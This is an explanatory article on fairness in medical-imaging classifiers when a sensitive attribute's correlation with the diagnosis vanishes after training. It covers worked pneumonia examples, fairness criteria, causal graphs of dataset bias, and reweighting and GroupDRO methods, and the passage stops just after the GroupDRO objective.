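# Fairness algorithms when a sensitive attribute's correlations disappear after training

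## What goes wrong when a correlation seen in training disappears?

Algorithmic fairness is the part of machine learning that deals with differences in how well a predictive model works for different groups of people, such as men and women or younger and older patients. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* that most methods for reducing these differences during training assume that the model will be used on data with the same distribution as its training data. Often the distributions differ, which is called a distribution shift, and one kind of shift directly affects fairness. A classifier can learn that sex, race or age is correlated with a diagnosis in its training data. If that correlation is much weaker where a hospital uses the classifier, relying on it causes errors and can push the predictions for two groups in opposite directions.

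### A worked example

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from equal numbers of men and women. The prevalence of pneumonia (the share of patients who have it) is 30% among the men and 10% among the women. The gap might reflect real differences in illness or the way the hospital selected its patients. A second hospital then adopts the model. It also sees equal numbers of men and women, but prevalence there is 20% in both sexes.

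A patient's scan shows a shadow that is four times as likely in someone with pneumonia as in someone without, whatever the patient's sex. Bayes' rule tells us how to combine this evidence with the prevalence. In its simplest form it works on odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

$$\text{odds after the scan} = 4 \times \text{odds before the scan}$$

For a man in the training population, the odds before the scan are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by four gives odds of 1.71, or a probability of 1.71/2.71 = 0.63. For a woman, the odds start at 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, and rise to 0.44, which gives a probability of 0.31. A model that uses sex and has learned the training data perfectly will return these two probabilities. At the second hospital, the odds before the scan are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for both men and women, so the odds after it are 1 and the correct probability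 is 0.50.

If the second hospital treats every patient whose predicted probability is 0.4 or more, it will treat the man, at 0.63, and send the woman home, at 0.31, although she has the same shadow and her actual chance of pneumonia is 50%.

A model that ignored sex would have learned from all the training patients together, of whom 20% have pneumonia. It would give anyone with the shadow a 0.50 probability of pneumonia, which is correct at the second hospital. But on the training population it is the worse of the two models, because it overstates the risk for women and understates it for men. Suppose the shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without (a ratio of four), and the scan contains no other evidence. With the threshold at 0.4, the two models perform as follows among 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

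| Population and model | Missed cases, men | Missed cases, women | False alarms, men | False alarms, women | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, model uses sex | 60 | 100 | 140 | 0 | 85% |
| Training, model ignores sex | 60 | 20 | 140 | 180 | 80% |
| Test, model uses sex | 40 | 200 | 160 | 0 | 80% |
| Test, model ignores sex | 40 | 40 | 160 | 160 | 80% |

Ignoring sex lowers accuracy on the training population by five percentage points. The model that uses sex never flags a woman, because even with the shadow, her probability of pneumonia reaches only 0.31. This makes the model more accurate in training, where few women have pneumonia, but at the second hospital it misses all 200 women who have it.

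Overall accuracy does not show this. Both models make 80% of decisions correctly at test time, because a woman with the shadow is then exactly as likely to have pneumonia as not, so flagging and not flagging these women produce equally many errors. But a threshold of 0.4 is the best choice for a hospital only if a missed pneumonia is one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. With misses weighted that way, the model that uses sex has an error total of 380 on the training population and 520 at test time, while the model that ignores sex has a total of 440 on both.

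The model that uses sex still ranks patients of the same sex correctly, so a woman with the shadow scores higher than a woman without it. The harm comes from applying a single threshold to both sexes' scores. Group differences in real models often have this form. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models within each of two hospitals. The ability to rank patients did not differ significantly between race groups in any model. At the shared threshold, the rate of false alarms differed significantly in 107 of the models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 per 100 scans without the finding, and in 54 at the other, with a median gap of 6. The test patients came from the same data collections as the training patients, so the study does not show that a vanished correlation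 caused these differences.

### The elements of the problem

In general notation, the scan is the input $X$, and the label $Y$ is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. The patient's sex is the sensitive attribute $A$, which defines the groups we compare to judge fairness. The model turns $X$ into a score $S$ between 0 and 1, and the threshold turns the score into a decision $\hat{Y}$.

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, chooses the model parameters $\theta$ that give the smallest average error over the $n$ training patients:

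$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the score for patient $i$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far that score is from the true label. The attribute $A$ does not appear in the formula. If a patient's sex helps predict the label among the training patients, a model that uses it reaches a lower average error, so training will favour that model.

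An image model usually consists of a neural network that condenses the image into a list of numbers (often several hundred), called the representation $R$, and a simpler classifier that computes the score from $R$. Some fairness methods try to remove information about $A$ from $R$, while others reweight the training data or adjust the finished predictions.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) give the example of the metal marker that a radiology technician places in the corner of a chest X-ray. A model trained on images from one hospital where pneumonia is common may learn to rely on that hospital's marker, which is much simpler than the patterns of a diseased lung. They suggest that a model might use features typical of a race, an age group or a sex in the same way.

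The comparison is limited because a patient's sex or age is sometimes a reason to suspect a disease, while a metal marker is never a reason to suspect pneumonia. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, accept that prevalence may legitimately vary between populations and leave it to domain experts to judge each case. The pneumonia table illustrates their principle that keeping information from a model can only make its predictions worse, unless the information's predictive power is spurious and will be gone at test time.

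### Three definitions of fairness

Whether either pneumonia model is fair depends on the definition of fairness. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. Equalized odds requires the same true-positive rate (the share of sick patients the model flags) and the same false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients it flags) in every group. Calibration by group requires scores to match observed rates within each group, so 30% of men with a score of 0.3 should turn out to have pneumonia, and likewise for women. The table gives these conditions in symbols for any two groups $a$ and $b$ and applies them to the two models on the training population.

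| Criterion | Condition | Model uses sex | Model ignores sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$ | Fails: flags 38% of men, no women | Fails: flags 38% of men, 26% of women |
| Equalized odds | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | Fails: true-positive rates 80% and 0%, false-positive rates 20% and 0% | Holds: 80% and 20% in both sexes |
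| Calibration by group | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = s$ for every score $s$ | Holds | Fails: a score of 0.50 means 63% for men, 31% for women |

Parity and equalized odds also have stricter versions that apply to the score itself and so guarantee equality at every threshold. The stricter version of equalized odds is often called separation.

When prevalence differs between groups, a useful model generally cannot satisfy calibration, separation and demographic parity at once. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025), a model that fits each group well is calibrated in each but violates separation and demographic parity.

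### Other ways in which test data can differ

Two hospitals rarely differ in one respect only, and the word "shift" covers changes with quite different consequences. Roh and colleagues isolate the link between label and group by measuring it with Pearson's correlation coefficient. For a binary label and two groups, coded 1 for men and 0 for women, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \frac{P(Y{=}1,A{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0,A{=}0) - P(Y{=}1,A{=}0)\,P(Y{=}0,A{=}1)}{\sqrt{P(Y{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0)\,P(A{=}1)\,P(A{=}0)}}$$

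In the pneumonia example, the correlation coefficient is (0.15 × 0.45 − 0.05 × 0.35)/0.20 = 0.25 in training and zero at the second hospital. Roh and colleagues call any difference in the coefficient between two datasets a correlation shift.

That definition is a little too broad to isolate a vanishing correlation. If women came to make up 80% of the patients, the coefficient would fall from 0.25 to 0.23 even though prevalence stayed at 30% in men and 10% in women. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, a survey by Shao, Lin and colleagues (2024), defines a narrower condition called "dependence shift". Either the prevalence within groups, $P(Y \mid A)$, changes while the group sizes, $P(A)$, stay fixed, or the mix of groups among the sick and the healthy, $P(A \mid Y)$, changes while overall prevalence, $P(Y)$, stays fixed. The original example meets both versions. Half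 of the patients are women and a fifth of all patients have pneumonia both before and after the change, and the shadow means the same thing throughout.

With those quantities fixed, the next table gives the correct probability of pneumonia for a patient with the shadow after each of the other shifts occurs on its own. In every row, the model that uses sex still returns 0.63 for a man and 0.31 for a woman, and the model that ignores sex still returns 0.50.

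| What changes after training | Correct answer, man | Correct answer, woman |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| The correlation vanishes: prevalence becomes 20% in both sexes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group sizes: women become 80% of patients | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Overall prevalence: it halves, to 15% in men and 5% in women | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Image appearance: a new scanner shows the shadow in 40% of healthy patients | 0.46 | 0.18 |

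Ignoring sex corrects the predictions only when the correlation disappears. If just the group sizes change, the model that uses sex remains exactly correct, while the one that ignores it now overestimates the risk even on average, since 39% of all patients with the shadow have pneumonia. A fall in overall prevalence makes both models overestimate the risk for everyone. The new scanner does too, but for a different reason, and it needs a different remedy.

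*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) defines the terms that much of the medical literature uses for these cases. In a prevalence shift, $P(Y)$ changes but the appearance of the disease, $P(X \mid Y)$, does not, so someone who knows the new prevalence can put it into Bayes' rule and keep the rest of the model. An acquisition shift comes from a different scanner or imaging protocol. In a manifestation shift, the disease itself takes a different form in the body, and in an annotation shift, the same image would receive a different label. Castro and colleagues see no general way to correct for the last two without strong assumptions about how the change came about.

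Mistaking one kind of shift for another can do harm. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a change in the images can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence. If a model gave more high scores after a hospital bought a new scanner, the hospital might conclude that pneumonia had become more common, adjust the model for a higher prevalence, and make it less reliable.

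### Reading sex, age and race from a medical image

Leaving the patient's sex out of the data does not make a model ignore it, because the image may give it away. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust* *Image Analysis*, describe the mechanism with the law of total probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

The prediction from an image is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by the probability of each group given that image. If the image clearly shows that a patient with the shadow is a woman, her prediction is the one for women, 0.31. If the shadow is the only clue to her sex, the weights are 0.59 for a man and 0.41 for a woman, and the average is 0.50. The weight for a man is higher because pneumonia, and therefore the shadow, is more common among men in training. Her prediction falls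 below the threshold of 0.4 once the image makes the probability that she is a woman greater than about 72%.

Real images often allow far more certainty than that. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict patients' groups from images in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group receives a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. On two large American collections of chest X-rays, the AUC was at least 0.92 for age, 0.94 for race (white or non-white) and 0.98 for sex. Sex was hardest to predict from one dataset of retinal photographs, where the AUC was 0.64. This low value seems specific to that dataset rather than typical of retinal images. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*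 cites an analysis of two other collections in which a network reached 0.97 for sex and estimated age to within 3.3 years on average.

Models can encode demographic information without being trained on demographic labels. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) studied three foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once on huge collections of images and then reuse for many tasks. Without changing the networks, they fitted linear classifiers to predict sex, age and race from the networks' representations of chest X-rays. Across the three models, the AUC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, from 0.78 to 0.90 for age and from 0.68 to 0.78 for race. The network with the highest values had been trained on images from the same collection, which may have inflated its results, but a general-purpose network with no specialisation in radiology still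 reached 0.98 for sex. Even after Askari and Golnari applied a method that erases whatever a linear classifier can read, a small neural network recovered sex from the best of the three representations with an AUC of 0.99.

A doctor looking at the same image would often not notice the cue. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, and asked them to identify each patient's sex, age and race. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race. A linear classifier on a foundation model's representation reached 0.78 for identifying Black patients.

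Not every model shows this ability. *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* reports a test in which five general-purpose chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both since superseded), guessed patients' sex from wrist X-rays. Their accuracy ranged from 44% to 64%, while always answering "male" would have scored 56%. However, asking a chatbot is a weaker test than fitting a classifier to a network's internal representation, so poor guesses do not prove that the network lacks the information.

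A model also does not necessarily use what its representation contains. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear formula could predict from the characteristic. They then retrained classifiers for ten findings and measured how far the AUC fell. Sex was the easiest characteristic to predict from the representation, with an AUC of 0.94, yet subtracting it lowered the classifiers' AUC by less than 0.001. Race (Black or white) could be predicted with an AUC of 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the classifiers' AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.77, but subtracting it caused the largest drop, 0.018.

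The losses tracked how strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding in the hospital's own data. Kim and colleagues measured this by the odds ratio, which is the odds of the finding among patients with the characteristic divided by the odds among those without it. The odds ratio alone accounted for half of the variation in the losses. This fits the account of ordinary training above, in which a model uses an attribute to the extent that it helps on the training data. The small losses for sex and race are less reassuring than they look, because the subtraction left nonlinear traces from which a small network could still predict sex at 0.97, and because the test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients. In the pneumonia example, the odds ratio between being male and having the disease is 3.9, so inferring a patient's sex from the scan would considerably help a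 model trained there.

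## Why is a sensitive attribute correlated with the diagnosis in the first place?

In the pneumonia example, 30% of the men and 10% of the women in the training data were diagnosed with the disease. Men at that hospital might really catch pneumonia more often, women with pneumonia might be less likely to get a scan, or doctors might fail to diagnose it in women. The cause affects whether the correlation will still exist at another hospital and whether a model should use it. Researchers describe the possible causes with causal graphs.

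### How to read a causal graph

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows. The arrow in "sunlight → skin damage" means that changing people's exposure to sunlight, with all else held constant, would change their chance of having damaged skin cells. Two variables with no arrow between them can still be correlated through a third. Castro and colleagues illustrate the three basic patterns with skin cancer.

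| Pattern | Example | Are the outer two variables correlated? | Are they correlated among people with the same value of the middle variable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | sunlight → skin damage → skin cancer | Yes | No |
| Common cause | skin damage ← sunlight → vitamin D | Yes | No |
| Common effect | sunlight → skin damage ← genetic predisposition | No | Yes |

The last row is the least intuitive. Among people with damaged skin, those who have had little sun are more likely to have the genetic predisposition, because something must have caused the damage. The same effect can arise in medical datasets because they contain only people who reached the hospital. If sex and illness both affect who gets a scan, they will usually be correlated among the scanned patients even if they are unrelated in the population.

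In a larger graph, the same rules apply along every path between two variables, and the full procedure is called d-separation. Leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption, since it rules out any direct effect of one variable on the other.

### The graph for diagnosis from images

A disease changes how a scan looks, so a model that diagnoses the disease from the scan infers a cause from its effect. Such tasks are called anti-causal. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) draw a graph for these tasks that separates the patient's true condition, $Z$, which nobody observes directly, from the label in the records, $Y$, which may be wrong.

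They also split the image $X$ into two parts. The disease causes the features $X_Z$, such as a shadow on the lung, and the sensitive attribute causes the features $X_A$, such as the outline of breast tissue. The simplest version of the graph has three arrows: $Z \to Y$, $Z \to X_Z$ and $A \to X_A$. No path connects $X_A$ to $Y$, so once we know about the shadow, the outline of the breast tissue tells us nothing more about the label:

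$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z)$$

A distribution that meets this condition is unbiased. The pneumonia training data do not meet it, because a man and a woman with the same shadow had different chances of disease. At the second hospital, their chances were equal, so its data are unbiased.

"Unbiased" here describes only the data. A model trained on unbiased data can still perform badly for one group, for instance because the group is small and the model has not learned its cases well. A "biased" distribution also need not be unjust. If a disease is more common in older people, features that reveal age will help to predict it, so the data will not meet the condition for being unbiased.

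### Three kinds of disparity

The condition fails when a path connects the attribute to the disease, to the disease's appearance or to the label. Jones and colleagues call the results prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities, respectively.

| Disparity | What differs between groups $a$ and $b$ | Added arrow | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | $P(Z \mid a) \neq P(Z \mid b)$ | $A \to Z$ | Equal access to the clinic, or a population with different risks |
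| Presentation | $P(X_Z \mid Z, a) \neq P(X_Z \mid Z, b)$ | $A \to X_Z$ | Scanning both groups at the same stage of disease |
| Annotation | $P(Y \mid Z, a) \neq P(Y \mid Z, b)$ | $A \to Y$ | Labelling both groups by the same rules |

A prevalence disparity can exist in the population itself. Older people are more likely to have Alzheimer's disease, so age will help a model predict the disease from brain scans at almost any hospital. But the disparity can also come from how patients enter a dataset. *No Fair Lunch* gives the example of a model that predicts biopsy results from images of skin lesions, in a place where patients of some races have less access to a dermatology clinic. The data include only patients who reach the clinic, which can make race and disease correlated in the records. This correlation would disappear at a clinic that everyone could reach equally easily.

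Prevalence in one group can also change over time. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new contraceptive pill that affects women's risk of a disease but not men's. Researchers also change the prevalence in a dataset when they add or remove cases to balance it.

When prevalence differs between groups, even genuine signs of disease help predict a patient's group, as the shadow did in the pneumonia example. Parikh and colleagues therefore argue that being able to predict the group from a model's representation does not prove that the model relies on a shortcut.

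In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in different groups. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. *CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), which looks different in a smaller chest. Medical practice can have the same effect. If doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors elsewhere, the disease will look more advanced in that region's scans.

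This disparity can arise even when group and diagnosis are uncorrelated overall. Suppose 20% of both sexes have pneumonia, and the shadow appears in 80% of sick men, 40% of sick women and 20% of healthy people of either sex. A man with the shadow then has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and a woman with it has a 33% chance. Sex alone does not help predict the disease, but it does help once the model has seen the scan, because sex and disease both affect whether the shadow appears. The scan also contains less evidence about women. A doctor who treated everyone with the shadow would be applying the same rule to both sexes, but would miss 20% of sick men and 60% of sick women. Jones and colleagues therefore warn that when a disease presents differently across groups, performance gaps alone are not a meaningful measure of a model's bias.

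An annotation disparity means that patients with the same condition receive different labels. *No Fair Lunch* gives the example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English. An image classifier trained on its output could learn to associate the scanners used in Spanish-speaking areas with the wrong labels. Another example concerns osteoporosis. Doctors consider age when they choose between diseases that look alike on a CT scan, so an older and a younger patient with the same features may properly receive different diagnoses.

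Suppose again that 20% of men and 20% of women have pneumonia, but now the shadow appears in 80% of all sick patients and doctors record half of the sick women as healthy. A model that fits these records perfectly will give a woman with the shadow a 25% probability of having pneumonia, when her actual chance is 50%.

Whether a real model makes this mistake depends on how well it can distinguish the groups. Jones and Glocker tested this on the eleven combinations of dataset and attribute for which they had measured how well a classifier could predict the group. For each combination, they randomly relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on the original labels. When the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, the mislabelling caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above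 that level, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group as the AUC rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected. A model that cannot distinguish the groups has to apply one rule to everyone, and the correct labels from the other group keep that rule roughly right.

Biased labels also make errors harder to detect, because a test on data with similarly biased labels will count the model's mistakes as correct answers. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) studied this problem in classifying breast density from mammograms, with 30% label bias in one direction. It concluded that anyone choosing a decision threshold needs to know whether the validation labels are biased.

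### How the environment changes the data

A disparity between groups does not make a model less accurate if the disparity is the same in training and in use. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) represents what changes by adding an environment variable, $S$, to the graph. (In the definition of calibration, $S$ was the model's score.) $S$ is 0 for the training data and 1 for the data the hospital uses the model on. An arrow from $S$ to a variable means that the variable's distribution, given its direct causes, may differ between the two datasets. If there is no arrow, that distribution stays the same.

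An arrow $S \to A$ could represent a hospital with older patients, and $S \to X$ could represent a different camera. $S \to Y$ could represent a change in either prevalence or labelling, because this graph has no separate variable for the true condition. A vanishing correlation needs only the arrow $S \to Y$. With $A$ affecting both the label and the image, the joint distribution is

$$P(X, Y, A \mid S) = P(A)\; P(Y \mid A, S)\; P(X \mid Y, A)$$

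Only $P(Y \mid A)$, the prevalence in each group, depends on the environment. How sick and healthy members of each group look, $P(X \mid Y, A)$, is fixed. By Bayes' rule, the correct prediction for a patient in group $a$ then changes in a simple way:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{new odds of disease in group } a}{\text{old odds of disease in group } a}$$

For a woman with the shadow, the fraction is 2.25, which raises her probability of pneumonia from 31% to the correct 50%. This is the same correction as for an ordinary prevalence shift, but applied separately to each sex.

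The equation also covers changes that strengthen a correlation or alter the overall prevalence. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, study a narrower set of changes, dependence shifts that leave overall prevalence fixed. One of the resulting distributions is an idealised one in which label and attribute are independent. They also assume that every combination of label and group found at test time occurs in training. If the training data contained no women with pneumonia, a model could not learn from that data what such patients look like.

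Of the three disparities, only a prevalence disparity can disappear in exactly this way. In the presentation example, sex and diagnosis were uncorrelated from the start, and scanning men and women at the same stage would change $P(X \mid Y, A)$. Correcting the labels changes both distributions. When doctors recorded half of the sick women as healthy, 27% of the women labelled healthy had the shadow, and correction would lower this to 20%. A guarantee that assumes a fixed $P(X \mid Y, A)$ may therefore not apply when a hospital improves its labelling. It may also not apply to one of Parikh and colleagues' own examples of a change in prevalence, the introduction of diagnostic criteria that fit one group better. If the new criteria include milder cases, the typical scan of a patient labelled sick will change too.

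Real shifts often involve several arrows. Schrouff and colleagues describe how a new device could produce different images and also be used on different patients, who may be healthier or sicker than those in the training data. When they compared skin images from the United States and Colombia, they found statistical evidence of arrows from $S$ to the attributes, the labels and the images.

### When the input causes the label

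Holding $P(X \mid Y, A)$ fixed makes sense because the disease causes the image. To check this, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image before the label was assigned. Editing a picture of a lesion would not change a biopsy result, so predicting the result from the picture is an anti-causal task. The edit might well change a dermatologist's verdict that the lesion looks suspicious, so in that case the image causes the label. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may have relied on both the image and other evidence, such as blood tests.

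A correlation can disappear harmlessly when the input causes the label. Makar and D'Amour mention the example of predicting cardiovascular disease from risk factors that differ between groups. Suppose 20% of people with high blood pressure develop heart disease, compared with 5% of everyone else, and sex makes no further difference. If 60% of men and 20% of women have high blood pressure, 14% of men and 8% of women will develop the disease. If the share with high blood pressure then becomes 40% in both sexes, the disease rate becomes 11% in both, and sex is no longer correlated with the disease.

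A model that predicts the disease from blood pressure needs no correction, because the risk at each level of blood pressure has not changed. The share of women with heart disease who have high blood pressure rises from 50% to 73%, so $P(X \mid Y, A)$ has changed. In this task $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable, whereas in the anti-causal task $P(X \mid Y, A)$ was. The model is safe only if its inputs include everything through which sex affects the disease. Otherwise, it may use other signs of sex in place of the missing inputs, which can cause errors when the correlation changes.

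### Which correlations should a model use?

A causal graph can show where a correlation comes from, but people have to decide whether a model should use it. Jones and colleagues divide causal pathways into fair and unfair ones. As a rough guide, they suggest imagining an unbiased place where the model might be used and asking whether the pathway would still exist there. Age would still affect the risk of Alzheimer's disease, so that pathway is fair, but a past habit of underdiagnosing one group should be gone, so that pathway is unfair. The fairest model is then the one that would perform best if all unfair pathways were removed, which makes any fairness problem a problem of distribution shift.

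The guide is useful, but it assumes that we already know what an unbiased hospital would be like. Unequal access to care may well persist at the next hospital. A model that had learned the resulting correlation would then score well in tests while still underestimating the risk for people who rarely reach a clinic. *No Fair Lunch* calls the guide simplistic and adds two questions: whether a known biological mechanism explains the difference, and whether a medical ethicist would consider it appropriate to use the information.

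Forcing a model to ignore age when it predicts Alzheimer's disease would throw away medically relevant information. If the model cannot estimate age well from the scan, giving it the patient's age may even be better, since doctors also consider risk factors that are not visible in an image.

Physiology and data collection can be hard to separate. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) distinguishes valid demographic correlations from bias that comes from collecting too little data on some groups, but notes that valid correlations can contribute to this bias. For example, safety rules exclude pregnant patients from some procedures, so a biological difference leads to a gap in the data. A single correlation may also reflect both a real difference in risk and unequal access. In 2023, Jones and colleagues knew of no image analysis method that could block an unfair pathway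 while preserving a fair one.

### The same data can have different causes

More training data of the same kind will not necessarily show which pathway is responsible. In a sample of 1,000 women from the pneumonia training data, suppose 100 are labeled as having pneumonia, and 80 of them have the shadow. The other 900 are labeled healthy, and 180 of them have the shadow. At least three different situations would produce exactly these numbers.

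| What happened | Actual chance of pneumonia for a woman with the shadow, where the hospital will use the model | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Women have pneumonia less often than men, and this is also true at the new hospital | 31% | Keep using sex |
| 30% of both sexes have pneumonia, but women with pneumonia were only 26% as likely as healthy women to enter the training data | 63% | Rebalance the data or correct for prevalence |
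| 30% of both sexes have pneumonia, but it often leaves no shadow in women, and doctors missed 200 of the 300 cases | 46% | Relabel the data |

In the last row, 40 of the 200 missed cases have the shadow, the same proportion as among healthy women, so the records contain no sign of the error. A model that ignored sex would give every patient with the shadow a probability of 50%, which is wrong for women in all three situations, though close in the last. To choose the right response, the hospital needs information from outside the dataset, such as a survey of the local population or a second test on women whom doctors declared healthy.

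*No Fair Lunch* is named for the general version of this problem, which is that one can construct opposing causal models that fit any training dataset equally well, so a method that is right under one can be wrong under another. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a related result for tasks in which features of the input cause the label. An irrelevant attribute can be correlated with the label because the label affects it, because they have a common cause, or because of how people selected the data. The features a model should use are independent of the attribute overall if there is a common cause, but only among cases with the same label if the label affects the attribute or selection links the two. A method that always enforces the same kind of independence must therefore fail on some datasets,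 and one cannot in general tell from the data which kind is correct.

Knowing the cause of the correlation can help a great deal. Kaur and colleagues tested several methods on images of coloured handwritten digits, where the correlation between colour and label varied between datasets. Ordinary training reached 31% accuracy on the unseen test data, while a method that used information about how colour and label were related reached 70%. But the researchers had created the correlation themselves, and hospitals rarely know so much about their data.

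### Limits of the graphs

Experts can also disagree about the graph itself. Jia and colleagues use one with four variables: the attribute, the disease, the process that selects patients and the image. The attribute can affect the image directly, through the disease, through selection, or through the disease and then selection. They use the path through the disease to explain why a pneumothorax looks different in a smaller chest. In the graph from *No Fair Lunch*, this difference needs a direct arrow from the attribute to the disease features, because a path through the disease cannot explain differences among patients who all have it. The graph Jia and colleagues use has no separate variables for the true condition and the recorded label, so it cannot represent an annotation disparity.

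The division of an image into $X_Z$ and $X_A$ is an idealisation too. Makar and D'Amour assume that a model can recover the disease features from the image and that the attribute does not affect them. They find this plausible for pneumonia and sex, but not for heart conditions and age, because the same condition looks very different on a child's electrocardiogram and an adult's. Changing one part can also damage the other. In one benchmark of everyday photographs, researchers created two groups by turning some photographs grey. Training a model to ignore the difference made it worse at recognising the objects. Jones and colleagues suggest that removing colour altered the features that identify the objects, which would make it a presentation disparity.

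Finally, an arrow from race or sex is harder to interpret than an arrow from sunlight. We can imagine changing how much sun a person gets, but it is less clear what it would mean to change someone's race and hold everything else constant. Makar and D'Amour avoid part of this difficulty by asking only how a model performs when each group's share of the sick and the healthy changes. Researchers can test this by resampling existing data.

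## How do fairness methods try to stop a model using the correlation?

Resampling can change each group's share of sick and healthy people in training data as well as test data. Other methods change the model's representation or its decision thresholds. Every method works better for some future populations than for others.

### Reweighting and resampling

Suppose a hospital wants to train on data in which sex and pneumonia are independent, but has only the correlated data from the pneumonia example. The distribution of those data is $P(Y,A)\,P(X \mid Y,A)$. The hospital wants $P(Y)\,P(A)\,P(X \mid Y,A)$, which has the same overall prevalence, the same group sizes and the same disease appearance, but no correlation. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the weight for each patient:

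$$w(y,a) = \frac{P(Y=y)\,P(A=a)}{P(Y=y,\,A=a)}$$

Training then minimises the weighted average of the losses, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(y_i,a_i)\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$. This amounts to ordinary training on the distribution the hospital wanted.

| Patients | Share of the training data | Share if independent | Weight | Count out of 2,000, before and after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with pneumonia | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 300 → 200 |
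| Men without | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 700 → 800 |
| Women with pneumonia | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 100 → 200 |
| Women without | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 900 → 800 |

The weighted counts match the second hospital, where 20% of each sex has pneumonia. Including a patient's sex doesn't improve the predictions of a model trained on these counts, and the model gives anyone with the shadow a 0.50 probability of pneumonia. If the hospital instead resamples, drawing patients at random with chances proportional to their weights, the effect is the same on average.

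The method assumes that the correlation will be zero at test time and that everything else will stay the same. If the correlation persisted, the reweighted model would misestimate both sexes' risk, as the model that ignores sex did on the training population. Weighting also adds no information, because the 100 women with pneumonia count as 200 but the model still trains on only 100 scans of them.

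A common variant gives equal total weight to each of the four combinations of label and sex, called cells here.

This also removes the correlation, but it raises the prevalence in the weighted data to 50%, so the model gives anyone with the shadow a probability of 0.80. The hospital then has to correct the scores for the true prevalence.

Weights on training examples can lose their effect in large neural networks. If a network fits every example almost perfectly, its loss on each one is near zero, so doubling that loss changes little. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cite evidence that weighting makes little difference in such networks without regularisation. Regularisation is any technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, such as stopping training early or penalising large parameters.

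### Minimising the loss of the worst-off cell

Reweighting prepares a model for one particular test distribution. GroupDRO, the method Sagawa and colleagues studied, prepares it for every possible mixture of the cells (DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation). A model's average loss on a mixture can never exceed its loss on the worst cell, so it is enough to make that loss as small as possible:

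$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

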